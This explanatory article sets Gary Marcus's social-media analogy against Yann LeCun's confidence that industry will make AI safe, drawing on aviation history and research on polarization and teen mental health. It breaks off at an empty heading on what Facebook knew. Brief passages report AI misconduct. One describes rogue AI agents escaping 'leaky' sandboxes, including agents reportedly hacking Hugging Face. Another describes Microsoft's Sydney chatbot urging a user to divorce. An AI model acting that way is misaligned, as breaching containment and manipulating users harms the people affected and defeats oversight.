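# Gary Marcus's social-media analogy against Yann LeCun's confidence that industry will make AI safe

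## What Marcus and LeCun said

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, has made versions of the social-media analogy since 2023. He argues that the public should not rely on technology companies to make AI safe, because such companies failed to control the harms of social media. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was far more confident in the industry. In April 2023 he wrote that if engineers found no way to make advanced AI safe, they would not deploy it. The two disagree about self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own safety rules and no outside body can compel them.

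### The two men and the setting

Both men have been professors at New York University. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told a Senate committee that he held a chair in computer science there, was Meta's chief AI scientist and had co-founded FAIR, the company's research laboratory. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Marcus, now emeritus, wrote his dissertation on how children learn the English past tense and has since co-founded AI companies.

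Marcus and LeCun were once friends. LeCun used to call Marcus his favourite critic, as Marcus recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, and in 2017 they held a civil public debate at the university, moderated by the philosopher David Chalmers, about how to build AI rather than how to govern it. They fell out in January 2018, when Marcus published a critique of deep learning, the technique behind LeCun's prize, and LeCun dismissed it as "mostly wrong". Marcus told TechCrunch in May 2023 that he had sought another debate ever since and that LeCun would not agree to one. That June, LeCun argued about AI risk in the Munk Debate, where he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Marcus did not take part. The two men's comments on each other's views on safety are therefore scattered across posts and interviews, and many are addressed to third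 parties.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, prompted the debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. LeCun opposed it. Marcus signed, although he thought the letter imperfect and did not believe that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were close to human-level intelligence. He told The New York Times that he saw "a perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility, widespread adoption, lack of regulation" and many unknowns, and he repeats the remark in *The Open Letter Controversy*. In May he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. By the end of the year attention had moved to Brussels, where negotiators were settling the European Union's AI Act.

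### LeCun's assurance

LeCun gave this assurance in a Twitter exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. LeCun wrote that until somebody had a "semi credible design" for such a machine, they were "discussing the sex of angels". At worst, he said, engineers would fail to "figure out a good way to make them safe", in which case "we won't deploy them".

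LeCun left open the possibility of a dangerous machine. He made a conditional promise, which depends on the predictions that engineers will recognise an unsafe system before they release it and that its owner will then hold it back.

LeCun gave reasons for trusting the engineers. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, a transcript of his conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he called it very unlikely that people clever enough to build superintelligent systems would not be clever enough to give them good objectives. In another post from about that time, he described what he considered the normal course of any technology: a prototype, a small trial, a limited deployment, repairs, and then wider deployment. He said governments set safety standards "at that point".

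LeCun said less about AI's owners. In a post reported in The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he wrote that AI's makers are people and organisations capable of doing the "right things", and that a call to regulate research implies they are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. He also counted on outside pressure. In a post from autumn 2023, included in a dataset of his posts on Hugging Face, he predicted "huge pressures to get rid of unaligned AI systems from customers and regulators". He accepts rules on products but not on research.

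Yudkowsky brought up social media in the April exchange. LeCun had complained that talk of extinction frightened teenagers, and Yudkowsky answered that LeCun was a lead employee at Facebook and had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. That retort challenged LeCun's standing to complain, while Marcus's statements bear on whether the record of social media companies is evidence about AI companies.

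### Marcus's statements, 2023 to 2026

"We acted too slowly with social media," Marcus told the senators on 16 May 2023. His "we" includes lawmakers and the public, and he was criticizing delay, not accusing any company of breaking a promise.

Marcus came closest to aiming the comparison at LeCun in the TechCrunch interview that same week. He said LeCun thought there was "no possible harm" in using large language models, a paraphrase much stronger than anything in the April assurance. Marcus listed several harms: deliberate misinformation, accidental defamation, and the power to shape people's political beliefs through training data that the public cannot inspect. "It's like social media, but even more insidious," he said. He was comparing harms there, and he raised governance a few answers later, when he called Meta's release of its LLaMA model "a little bit careless" and objected that any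 company could put a system before 100 million customers with no governmental or scientific supervision.

In an essay of 12 June on two models of AI oversight, which a computing magazine reprinted as *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) noted with approval that senators had admitted being too slow on social media. He wrote that nobody would let the pharmaceutical industry regulate itself entirely, and that the AI industry should not be allowed to either. He had sat three feet from Altman at the hearing and thought him at least partly sincere in asking for regulation. But he argued that Altman's sincerity did not matter much, because Microsoft, which was rumoured to have access to all of OpenAI's models, could race ahead regardless. This is probably the best reply to LeCun in Marcus's writing, although it does not mention him, because "We won't deploy them" is a promise on behalf of every company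 able to deploy, which no scientist at one of those companies can make.

Marcus discusses LeCun by name in two later posts, neither of which mentions social media. The first, *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, from late November 2023, is about a quarrel on X. Marcus sided with LeCun on whether language models understand anything, but on regulation and AI risk he called LeCun "the one without a plausible argument, just a hope" that things would turn out all right. The second, *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, from December, disputes LeCun's claim that the Act's rules on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, were "added late in the text". Marcus replied that the French government had raised the subject in May 2022, and he accused LeCun and other technology executives of trying to undermine a finished compromise. This post adds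 little to the analogy beyond Marcus's view that LeCun speaks as an interested party. Marcus took the same view in *Elon Musk 1, Yann LeCun 1, Humanity*, about a public quarrel between the two men, where he remarked that LeCun was on Meta's payroll and often said things that were hard to explain otherwise.

In 2024 Marcus called social media an "appetizer", presumably for AI. That September he published a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*. In the interview *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Hendrix (2024) read him the book's closing lines, in which Marcus had written that if citizens can push the big companies towards safe and responsible AI, "we can avoid the mistakes of social media".

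In the interview, Marcus also gives his fullest account of why companies behave as they do. He uses the economic idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the company and its customers. His example is a factory that dumps chemicals in the river and leaves society to clean up. He said the costs of generative AI include deepfaked nude images of teenage girls, defamation, disinformation and unpaid use of artists' work, and that the companies pay for almost none of it.

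Marcus gave one example that bears directly on whether companies will withhold a product. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay. Users soon had it repeating Nazi slogans, and the company withdrew it within about twelve hours. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should get a divorce. Microsoft kept Sydney running, with what Marcus called "a few band-aids". Marcus argued that Microsoft acted differently the second time because ChatGPT had since shown how much money might be at stake. The comparison is telling, but it rests on only two cases, and an embarrassing chatbot is a much smaller matter than the machines LeCun was promising to withhold.

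Marcus kept making this argument in 2026, though more about government policy than about LeCun. In June, in a post that Sawyer (2026) recirculated, *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, he complained that a White House executive order made testing before release voluntary, so companies could ignore it. On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Marcus gave the interview for PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). His case seems to have included independent evaluators, judging by the questions for pupils in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026). A week later, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026), he warned that AI would cost lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks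 would be enough.

There is no known post in which Marcus makes the social-media analogy directly to LeCun, and no title in the 2023 *Sitemap* of Marcus's newsletter identifies one. The argument that follows is therefore a reconstruction from the statements above.

### The argument in steps

Marcus's remarks contain two arguments that are easy to run together. One is about companies:

1. Social media companies were largely free to set their own safety rules, and they did not keep the harms of their products in check.
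2. A main cause was incentive. The companies took the revenue, much of the cost fell on other people, and no outside body could make them act differently.
3. Companies that build AI have the same kind of incentive and are about as free of outside compulsion.
4. Where incentives and constraints are alike, past conduct is a fair guide to future conduct.
5. So nobody should rely on these companies' promise to make AI safe or withhold it, unless some outside body can enforce the promise.

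The other is about governments:

1. Governments left social media alone until it was in general use and its harms were hard to undo.
2. AI spreads and changes faster than legislatures can act.
3. So governments should have rules and a regulator in place before companies deploy powerful AI widely.

Marcus states each of these premises somewhere except the fourth step of the argument about companies, which he takes for granted. That step is a good place for a critic to start. The first premise in each list is an empirical claim that should be checked against the research on social media.

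With his argument about companies, Marcus directly challenges LeCun's assurance that "we won't deploy them." He can also use it to answer LeCun's complaint that regulators must think AI's makers are incompetent or evil. If the harm is an externality, decent and competent people will cause it too, because it never appears in their accounts. Marcus's argument about governments doesn't address LeCun's assurance, but it does challenge his picture of normal engineering, in which standards arrive after wide deployment. Marcus thinks that sequence went wrong with social media.

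One can hold either argument without the other. Someone could think that Facebook's managers did their honest best but governments were still too slow, or that the managers behaved badly but an early law would have been worse, perhaps by protecting Facebook from competitors. Marcus needs both the argument about the managers, to show that AI needs an outside enforcer, and the argument about governments, to show that it needs one now.

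Both arguments challenge a reason for LeCun's confidence, but neither shows that AI will be unsafe. If good objectives are as easy to design as he believes, companies with poor incentives will still ship safe machines, since safety will cost them little. Equally, scrupulous companies might fail because the technical problem is too hard. The history of social media is much more relevant to whether owners hold back a profitable product than to whether engineers can make a superhuman machine safe.

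LeCun's promise was about future systems more capable than people, but Marcus was mostly talking about chatbots already on sale, and he told TechCrunch that he did not consider current AI an existential threat. A company that tolerates slow, diffuse harm to strangers might still try to avoid a disaster that would kill its own staff and shareholders. The analogy therefore applies to LeCun's case only if the danger would not look like a disaster in advance or if competition would lead companies to ignore the warning. Marcus's point about Microsoft and Altman supports the second possibility.

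### What Marcus wants instead

Marcus (2023) gives his fullest list of remedies in *Replies to Senate Queries*, the written answers he sent to senators on 13 June 2023. He asked for a national AI agency, a global one to coordinate policy, and an approval process modelled on that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold. A company planning a large-scale release would have to submit a safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. Systems would be audited after release. Companies would also have to disclose far more about their training data, and license and watermark their systems so that investigators could trace harm to its source.

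Most of this is product regulation, meaning legal rules that apply to AI when companies sell or deploy it, and LeCun says he accepts such rules. Marcus and LeCun are closer on remedies than their tone suggests, but they disagree about the pause letter and about rules on foundation models.

Marcus told Hendrix that the agency was essential because senators cannot write a law for each new model, just as they cannot study the trial data for each new drug. He did not expect Congress to create it soon. He also wanted public money for research into more controllable kinds of AI and suggested that people boycott products whose makers do not pay artists and writers.

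The newest part of his case concerns liability, the duty to pay for damage one causes. In September 2026 the investor Joe Lonsdale argued for holding AI companies liable instead of regulating them, and David Sacks, an investor and ally of President Trump, spread the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agreed that AI companies should be liable but rejected the idea that liability should replace regulation. He wrote that aviation has both and would not be safe without regulation at several levels.

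The proposal deserves a serious reply, because liability is the standard remedy for an externality. It makes the company pay for the harm it causes. Marcus had given his objections at the 2023 hearing, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Marcus said litigation can take a decade or more. Existing law also has gaps. It was unclear how copyright applied, whether anybody could sue over misinformation produced wholesale, and whether Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from suits over what their users post, covered AI. A lawsuit also comes after the injury. The prospect of one can make a company more careful beforehand, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release, which LeCun promised companies would do themselves.

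Hawley's second objection is harder for Marcus to answer. The senator said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise. Marcus also fears this problem, known as regulatory capture. His slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund describe a bleak future in which a few companies are more powerful than states and shut out competitors with rules they devised themselves. His essay *Controlling AI* proposes including independent scientists, ethicists and civil-society groups when governments write the rules, but it does not explain how to keep them involved once the companies object.

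## LeCun's replies and the comparison with aircraft

LeCun also fears regulatory capture, which is one of his main reasons for wanting governments to leave AI research alone. But his confidence that AI will be safe comes from engineering, and his favourite example is the jet engine.

### LeCun's case

LeCun starts from the fact that people design AI and can choose what to build into it. In a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, he said engineers would hard-wire objectives and guardrails so that the system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke them. He thought choosing the guardrails would be easier than people suppose, because it resembles writing laws for humans. That comparison is not very reassuring, since people look for loopholes in laws and states need police and courts. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish for power. Orangutans are smart, he said, but they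 are not a social species and have no desire to dominate anybody.

LeCun also relies on testing. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reported his view that people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power to systems" without testing them thoroughly in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments). Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that he told the BBC that even a very advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if people realise it isn't safe they "just don't build" it. Not building an unsafe system goes further than his April promise not to deploy one.

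LeCun cites jets as evidence that the method works. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* reports that he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet, yet it became extremely reliable. (Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one that January, but none ran until 1937.) In a post that Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* reprints, he sets the comparison in 1925 and says safe long-haul flight took decades of careful work, not a "magical recipe". In the TIME interview, he sets it in 1960 and imagines a foolish manufacturer filling the first transatlantic jet with a thousand people without testing it.

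In the 1925 and 1930 versions of the comparison, LeCun argues that nobody can work out how to make a machine safe before it has a design. In the 1960 version, he argues instead that nobody would put passengers in an untested machine. Marcus disputes this second claim, which is about how manufacturers behave.

### What he would regulate

LeCun accepts rules on products and says they help to guarantee safety, but his position is often simplified, as in Gizmodo's October 2023 headline *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. In September 2023 he had told senators that democracies urgently needed common AI standards. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

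In the same testimony, LeCun praised the White House's voluntary commitments, which Meta had joined, as a reasonable balance. Voluntary commitments are self-regulation, so the product rules LeCun supports may be much less binding than Marcus wants.

LeCun firmly opposes rules on research, such as limits on models that exceed a certain size or take a certain amount of computing power to train. He thinks such limits become outdated, and pointed out that the PlayStation 2 games console exceeded an export limit on powerful computers when it came out in 2000. He also opposes licences for training large models. Kahn reported that LeCun thought the companies backing licences wanted to quash competition from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In the post to Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that The Decoder covered, LeCun accused Altman,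 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI of lobbying for rules that would favour their own companies. He said the outcome he feared was a handful of American and Chinese companies controlling AI.

When a company publishes a model for others to build on, the line between research and product is unclear. Marcus would probably treat such a large-scale release as a deployment that needs approval, while LeCun rejects any rule that would make open-source AI illegal or difficult. The labels "product" and "research" obscure this disagreement.

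LeCun made hardly any of these arguments to Marcus. He named Yudkowsky in the TIME interview, and he accused Altman and other executives of seeking regulatory capture. Marcus complained to TechCrunch that LeCun preferred to "subtweet" him, which means posting about someone without naming them. LeCun has no known reply to Marcus about social media.

Some of what LeCun told other people is relevant to Marcus's case. The risk of regulatory capture is a serious objection to Marcus's proposed agency, and the aircraft comparison challenges his view that governments must act before wide deployment. LeCun's plan for guardrails doesn't answer Marcus's argument about incentives, because a company can know how to make a product safe and still decline to pay for it.

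### Who made flying safe?

LeCun is right that engineers can make a frightening machine very safe, and that nobody could have written down the method in 1930. But TIME pointed out in an editor's note to his answer that the trial and error behind aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. Aviation engineers also had a lot of outside supervision.

According to Gizmodo, LeCun said that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. In a sense governments did that, since airworthiness rules were decades old when jet airliners arrived. In the United States, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952.

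The history does fit his distinction between products and research, because those rules covered aircraft that people flew, not the study of engines. But the distinction isn't clear-cut even in aviation, since an American manufacturer today needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it flies a prototype, possibly years before it has anything to sell.

The Comet crashes show how much accident investigators contributed. One Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954, and the airline, BOAC, voluntarily and no doubt sincerely grounded the rest of its fleet. Engineers made changes based on their best guesses, and flights resumed in March with the government's agreement, before anybody knew what was wrong. In April a second Comet broke up. The two crashes killed 56 people. The government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate, and scientists at a state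 laboratory put a fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until it split. The cause was metal fatigue. A public inquiry reported the findings, so rival manufacturers could learn from them too.

Liability is harder to credit with making aircraft safer. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed an airline was liable when a passenger died on an international flight, but capped the damages. The cap must have weakened the pressure on airlines, though it did not protect manufacturers.

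Nobody can say exactly how much of the credit for safer jet travel belongs to regulation. Turbine engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. But manufacturers never regulated themselves for any long stretch of the jet age, so its safety record cannot show that self-regulation works. The record supports LeCun's belief that patient engineering under product rules can make a dangerous technology safe. It also supports Marcus, who cites aviation himself, on the need for outside compulsion.

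### Survivorship bias

Another objection is that LeCun chooses only precedents that turned out well. In the Munk Debate he recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. A critic called this selection survivorship bias. Everything on the list proved safe, so the list shows only that people exaggerated the dangers of safe technologies. It leaves out airships, some pesticides and the food additives that turned out to cause cancer. Adding AI to the list assumes that AI is safe, which is what LeCun was trying to prove.

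The best reply to Marcus is that many safe technologies did not start out safe. Most ways of building an engine would cause a fire, and engineers found the good ones by trial and error. LeCun's precedent is therefore the process of fixing unsafe designs. Airships fit this precedent too, because passenger airships all but disappeared after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, much as LeCun says unsafe AI would.

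This reply works for failures that people can see, but much less well for a product like leaded petrol, which went on sale in 1923. Doctors were warning about it within a few years, yet the United States did not finally ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Cars ran well on it, so drivers had no reason to stop buying it, and nobody could trace a child's illness to a particular tank of fuel. The industry had seventy years to correct the product, but its customers weren't complaining of a fault.

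### Aircraft, social media and AI compared

Whether trial and error makes a product safe therefore depends on what happens when the product fails.

| | Aircraft | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly passengers and crew | Users, and some people who never signed up | Users, and strangers such as the victims of deepfakes; in the worst case that critics fear, everyone |
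| Can people see a failure and trace it? | Yes. Investigators usually find the cause of a crash | Often not. Much of the harm is slow, and researchers dispute its causes | Sometimes. A false accusation is easy to spot, but a gradual shift in political opinion is not |
| Do unsafe products lose customers? | Usually | Not reliably. A harmful feature can also be a popular one | Not reliably, especially when the harm falls on strangers |
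| Can the maker fix faults after release? | Yes, by grounding and repairing the fleet | Yes for the software, but not for harm already done | Yes for a model on the company's own servers, but not for copies that other people hold |

LeCun expects customers to push unaligned AI off the market. That pressure is unusually strong in aviation, because the people at risk are mostly those buying the tickets or flying the plane. It is much weaker when the harm falls on people other than the customers. On the first three questions, the AI now on sale looks more like social media than like aircraft.

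The difficulty of repairing a model after release is a particular problem for LeCun, because he favours publishing models. Kahn recounts that Meta gave LLaMA only to selected researchers in 2023, and that the whole model soon leaked, including its weights, the numbers it had learned in training. Nobody can withdraw a model from thousands of private computers the way an aircraft can be grounded. LeCun answered in his Senate testimony that open access lets more people find vulnerabilities and fix them publicly. That should improve the next version, but people could still use their copies of the old one. He also expects little harm, and told TIME that open generative models had been around for several years without the massive use for disinformation, cyberattacks or pathogens that people had predicted.

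### How much can precedents prove?

Any prediction from past cases depends on the reference class, the set of cases one decides to count. A small calculation illustrates this, but it is not an estimate of the risk from AI.

If *s* of *n* earlier cases were successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next case will be a success at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that every rate of success was equally likely before the evidence. Here, a success is a technology whose harms people brought under control.

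- If social media is the only precedent and counts as a failure, the answer is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1/3.
- Adding aircraft as a success gives (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 1/2.
- Adding writing, printing, trains and computers, all of which LeCun mentioned in the Munk Debate, gives (5 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 3/4.
- Adding airships, pesticides and food additives as failures gives (5 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 0.55.

The probability rose from a third to three quarters and fell back again mostly because the reference class changed, with no new facts about AI.

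The estimate also depends on what counts as success. Marcus is asking whether companies control harm when no outside body can force them to. An outside body could force aircraft makers to do so, so aviation is not a relevant precedent for his question, and the estimate returns to 1/3. That result is also weak, because the rule gives 1/2 with no precedents at all. Any force the social-media analogy has comes from the similarity of the incentives, not from counting cases.

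### Warning and stopping

A commenter on LeCun's April 2023 exchange with Yudkowsky framed the dispute better, arguing that it depends on how much warning people will get and how reliably an institution like Meta would stop building AI if it could not make it safe. The commenter also distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. Anyone counting on people to stop has good reason to want tests that detect danger and institutions that can slow a company down.

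LeCun expects plenty of warning before any AI system could become all-powerful. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system could not suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Critics such as Yudkowsky expect little or no warning, and the histories of aircraft and social media cannot settle this disagreement.

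History is more useful for judging whether companies stop, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a troubling example. One crashed in October 2018. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a software fix, and a second one crashed in March 2019. Authorities around the world grounded the plane only after the two crashes had killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing did not stop in time, even though the first crash was a clear warning and the company had strong commercial reasons to avoid another.

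Meta has withdrawn a flawed AI system at least once. In November 2022, it took Galactica, a system meant to help researchers, offline after scientists found that it made up references. Gizmodo quotes LeCun's reaction: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it." Galactica was a research demonstration, though, so Meta lost little by withdrawing it.

### LeCun after Meta

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which Constantin (2026) describes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* as a Paris company that builds world models for industry. A world model is an AI system that predicts how its surroundings will change and what its own actions will do.

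LeCun's views on safety are much the same. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he also had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents involving rogue AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He said many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

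This fits badly with LeCun's confidence in 2023 that people would test powerful systems in sandboxes first. He could answer that a leaky sandbox is an ordinary engineering fault that engineers will fix. But Marcus's analogy implies that companies will fail to prevent harm they could have prevented. The incidents also expose a gap in LeCun's preferred rules, since a law that applies only to products on sale may not cover agents a company runs in its own sandbox.

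In Seoul, LeCun said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, and he rejected calls to slow down. Much depends on who sets those standards and whether companies have to obey them. He added that developers can fine-tune large language models not to give dangerous answers. In June 2023 he had agreed with people who called such models unsafe, but said that they were "not the future" and that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. Developers have not abandoned them, and in a 2026 speech to the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun said that AI built around language models had already become a platform many people rely on. His plan for machines that are safe by construction doesn't cover these models.

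LeCun's departure from Meta weakens the charge of self-interest. Marcus had pointed out that Meta paid LeCun, who admitted to TIME that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent". But LeCun made the same case for open models at the United Nations after his salary stopped, which suggests that it did not explain his views. He also said he had tried without success to get Meta's leadership to play an important role in training a shared global model. Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that when the United States blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, LeCun called the policy mediaeval and compared it to banning the printing press.

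LeCun still has a financial interest, but a different one. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta's ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*, reported that he had raised $1 billion for an approach that competes with Meta's. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he calls language models a dead end. As a founder, he gains if customers doubt his rivals' technology and if governments don't regulate research. But he criticized language models and opposed regulating research before his company, AMI Labs, existed, so he very probably believes what he says. His stake is a reason to check his claims rather than dismiss them.

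The move also changes how far readers can rely on his April 2023 promise. When he wrote "we won't deploy them", he worked for one of the companies that would have to keep it. Now he can hold back only AMI's machines, and he thinks many other labs don't understand basic security.

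## Whether social media shows that self-regulation failed

Marcus's argument about companies starts from the claim that social media companies set their own safety rules and failed to control the harm. Researchers can use experiments and surveys to test whether social media did serious harm, but documents and testimony are better evidence of whether the companies knew about harms and did too little. LeCun has defended Facebook on both points, and his case is much stronger on harm than on the company's conduct.

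### Political polarization

The best-known experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker designed them with Meta, which altered the feeds of randomly chosen, consenting users while the researchers surveyed their opinions. Choosing users at random matters because heavy users may differ from other people for reasons unrelated to social media.

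Andrew Guess's team switched users from the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks by what each user is likely to engage with, to one that showed the newest posts first. In a separate experiment, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts. Brendan Nyhan's team cut what users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues had some users deactivate their accounts. Two later experiments, described below, tested the feed on X, formerly Twitter.

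| Change | Platform and period | Participants | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Facebook and Instagram, three months in 2020 | 23,391 and 21,373 | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Facebook, three months in 2020 | 23,377 | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Facebook, three months in 2020 | About 23,000 | None detected |
| Deactivation | Facebook and Instagram, six weeks in 2020 | 19,857 and 15,585 | Close to zero on polarization |
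| Hostile political posts moved up or down | X, ten days in 2024 | 1,256 | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party |
| Algorithmic or newest-first feed | X, seven weeks in 2023 | 4,965 | Algorithm moved some opinions to the right, with no change in hostility between parties |

The 2020 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook's algorithm was radicalising ordinary voters week by week. People who got the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, yet their politics did not change. But a person who leaves Facebook still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who use it, so no experiment on individuals can measure what would happen if a whole country left. Three months is also a short time, and most voters have made up their minds by the end of a presidential campaign.

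In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, during the study period. They found that the share of news from untrustworthy sources in users' feeds fell by about 24% and rose again after Facebook dropped the changes. The criticism mainly affects one of Guess's findings, that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy news than the newest-first feed did. It also means that the experiments tested Facebook while it was showing users less untrustworthy news than usual.

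The experiments on X did find effects. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder users' feeds without the company's help. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this with roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United States. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted, and the extension didn't work in the phone app.

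In the 2023 experiment, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2026, turning on X's algorithm moved users towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Turning it off had no comparable effect, probably because users kept following the conservative activists it had shown them. This weakens the reassuring reading of the 2020 results, since removing an algorithm for three months may not undo what it did over several years.

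LeCun made the sceptical case before most of this research existed. In tweets from March 2021, he said that polarization in America began before Facebook and had fallen in many countries that use Facebook just as much (The Next Web, 2021). He blamed cable news and talk radio. In June 2022, after reading a magazine article on the academic debate, LeCun (2022) summed it up as "it's complicated" and said the common narrative was "probably wrong".

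There is good evidence for doubting that social media is the main cause of political polarization. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, the philosopher Dan Williams cites work by Levi Boxell and colleagues which found that half of twelve rich countries became less polarized over four decades. In the United States, polarization rose most between 1996 and 2016 among older people, who used social media least. But Williams also notes that people who took a four-week break from Facebook in 2018 became slightly less polarized. International comparisons show that Facebook does not polarize every country, but they can't rule out that it worsens polarization in a country that already has two hostile parties and partisan television.

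### Teenagers' mental health

The largest experiments recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about children and teenagers, the group people worry about most. In the 2020 study, leaving Facebook or Instagram slightly improved people's average score on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.)

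Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had just gained access with students still waiting. Access worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This natural experiment is good evidence of cause and effect, but the students were older than the children in today's lawsuits and used a website with no endless scroll.

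For younger children, researchers mostly have to rely on observational studies. Jason Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children for several years from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but symptoms did not predict later use. It therefore seems less likely that the link exists simply because unhappy children go online more. A third factor, such as trouble at school, could still cause both the heavier use and the symptoms.

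Sceptics think social media's effect on adolescents' well-being is tiny. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. But their measure combined social media with other screen use, and an average can hide serious harm to a minority. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

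In August 2026, however, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found Meta's platforms a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). The court relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, who estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media.

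Epidemiologists call this kind of number an attributable fraction. If a share *p* of children use social media heavily and heavy use multiplies their risk by *R*, the fraction is *p*(*R* − 1)/(1 + *p*(*R* − 1)). For illustration, if *p* is 80% and heavy users' risk is a third higher, the fraction is 0.267/1.267, or 21%. If half of that extra risk comes from something else, such as family trouble, the fraction drops to about 12%. The formula does not determine which figure is right. Ward adjusted for other causes that the state's survey recorded, but no survey records all of them.

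Meta's experts testified that the studies do not prove that social media harms mental health. The judge thought their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh clinicians' testimony, company documents and statistics together. That is a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, because under New Mexico law a cause need only contribute to an injury alongside other causes. This approach does not settle the scientific dispute over the size of the effect.

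### What Facebook knew

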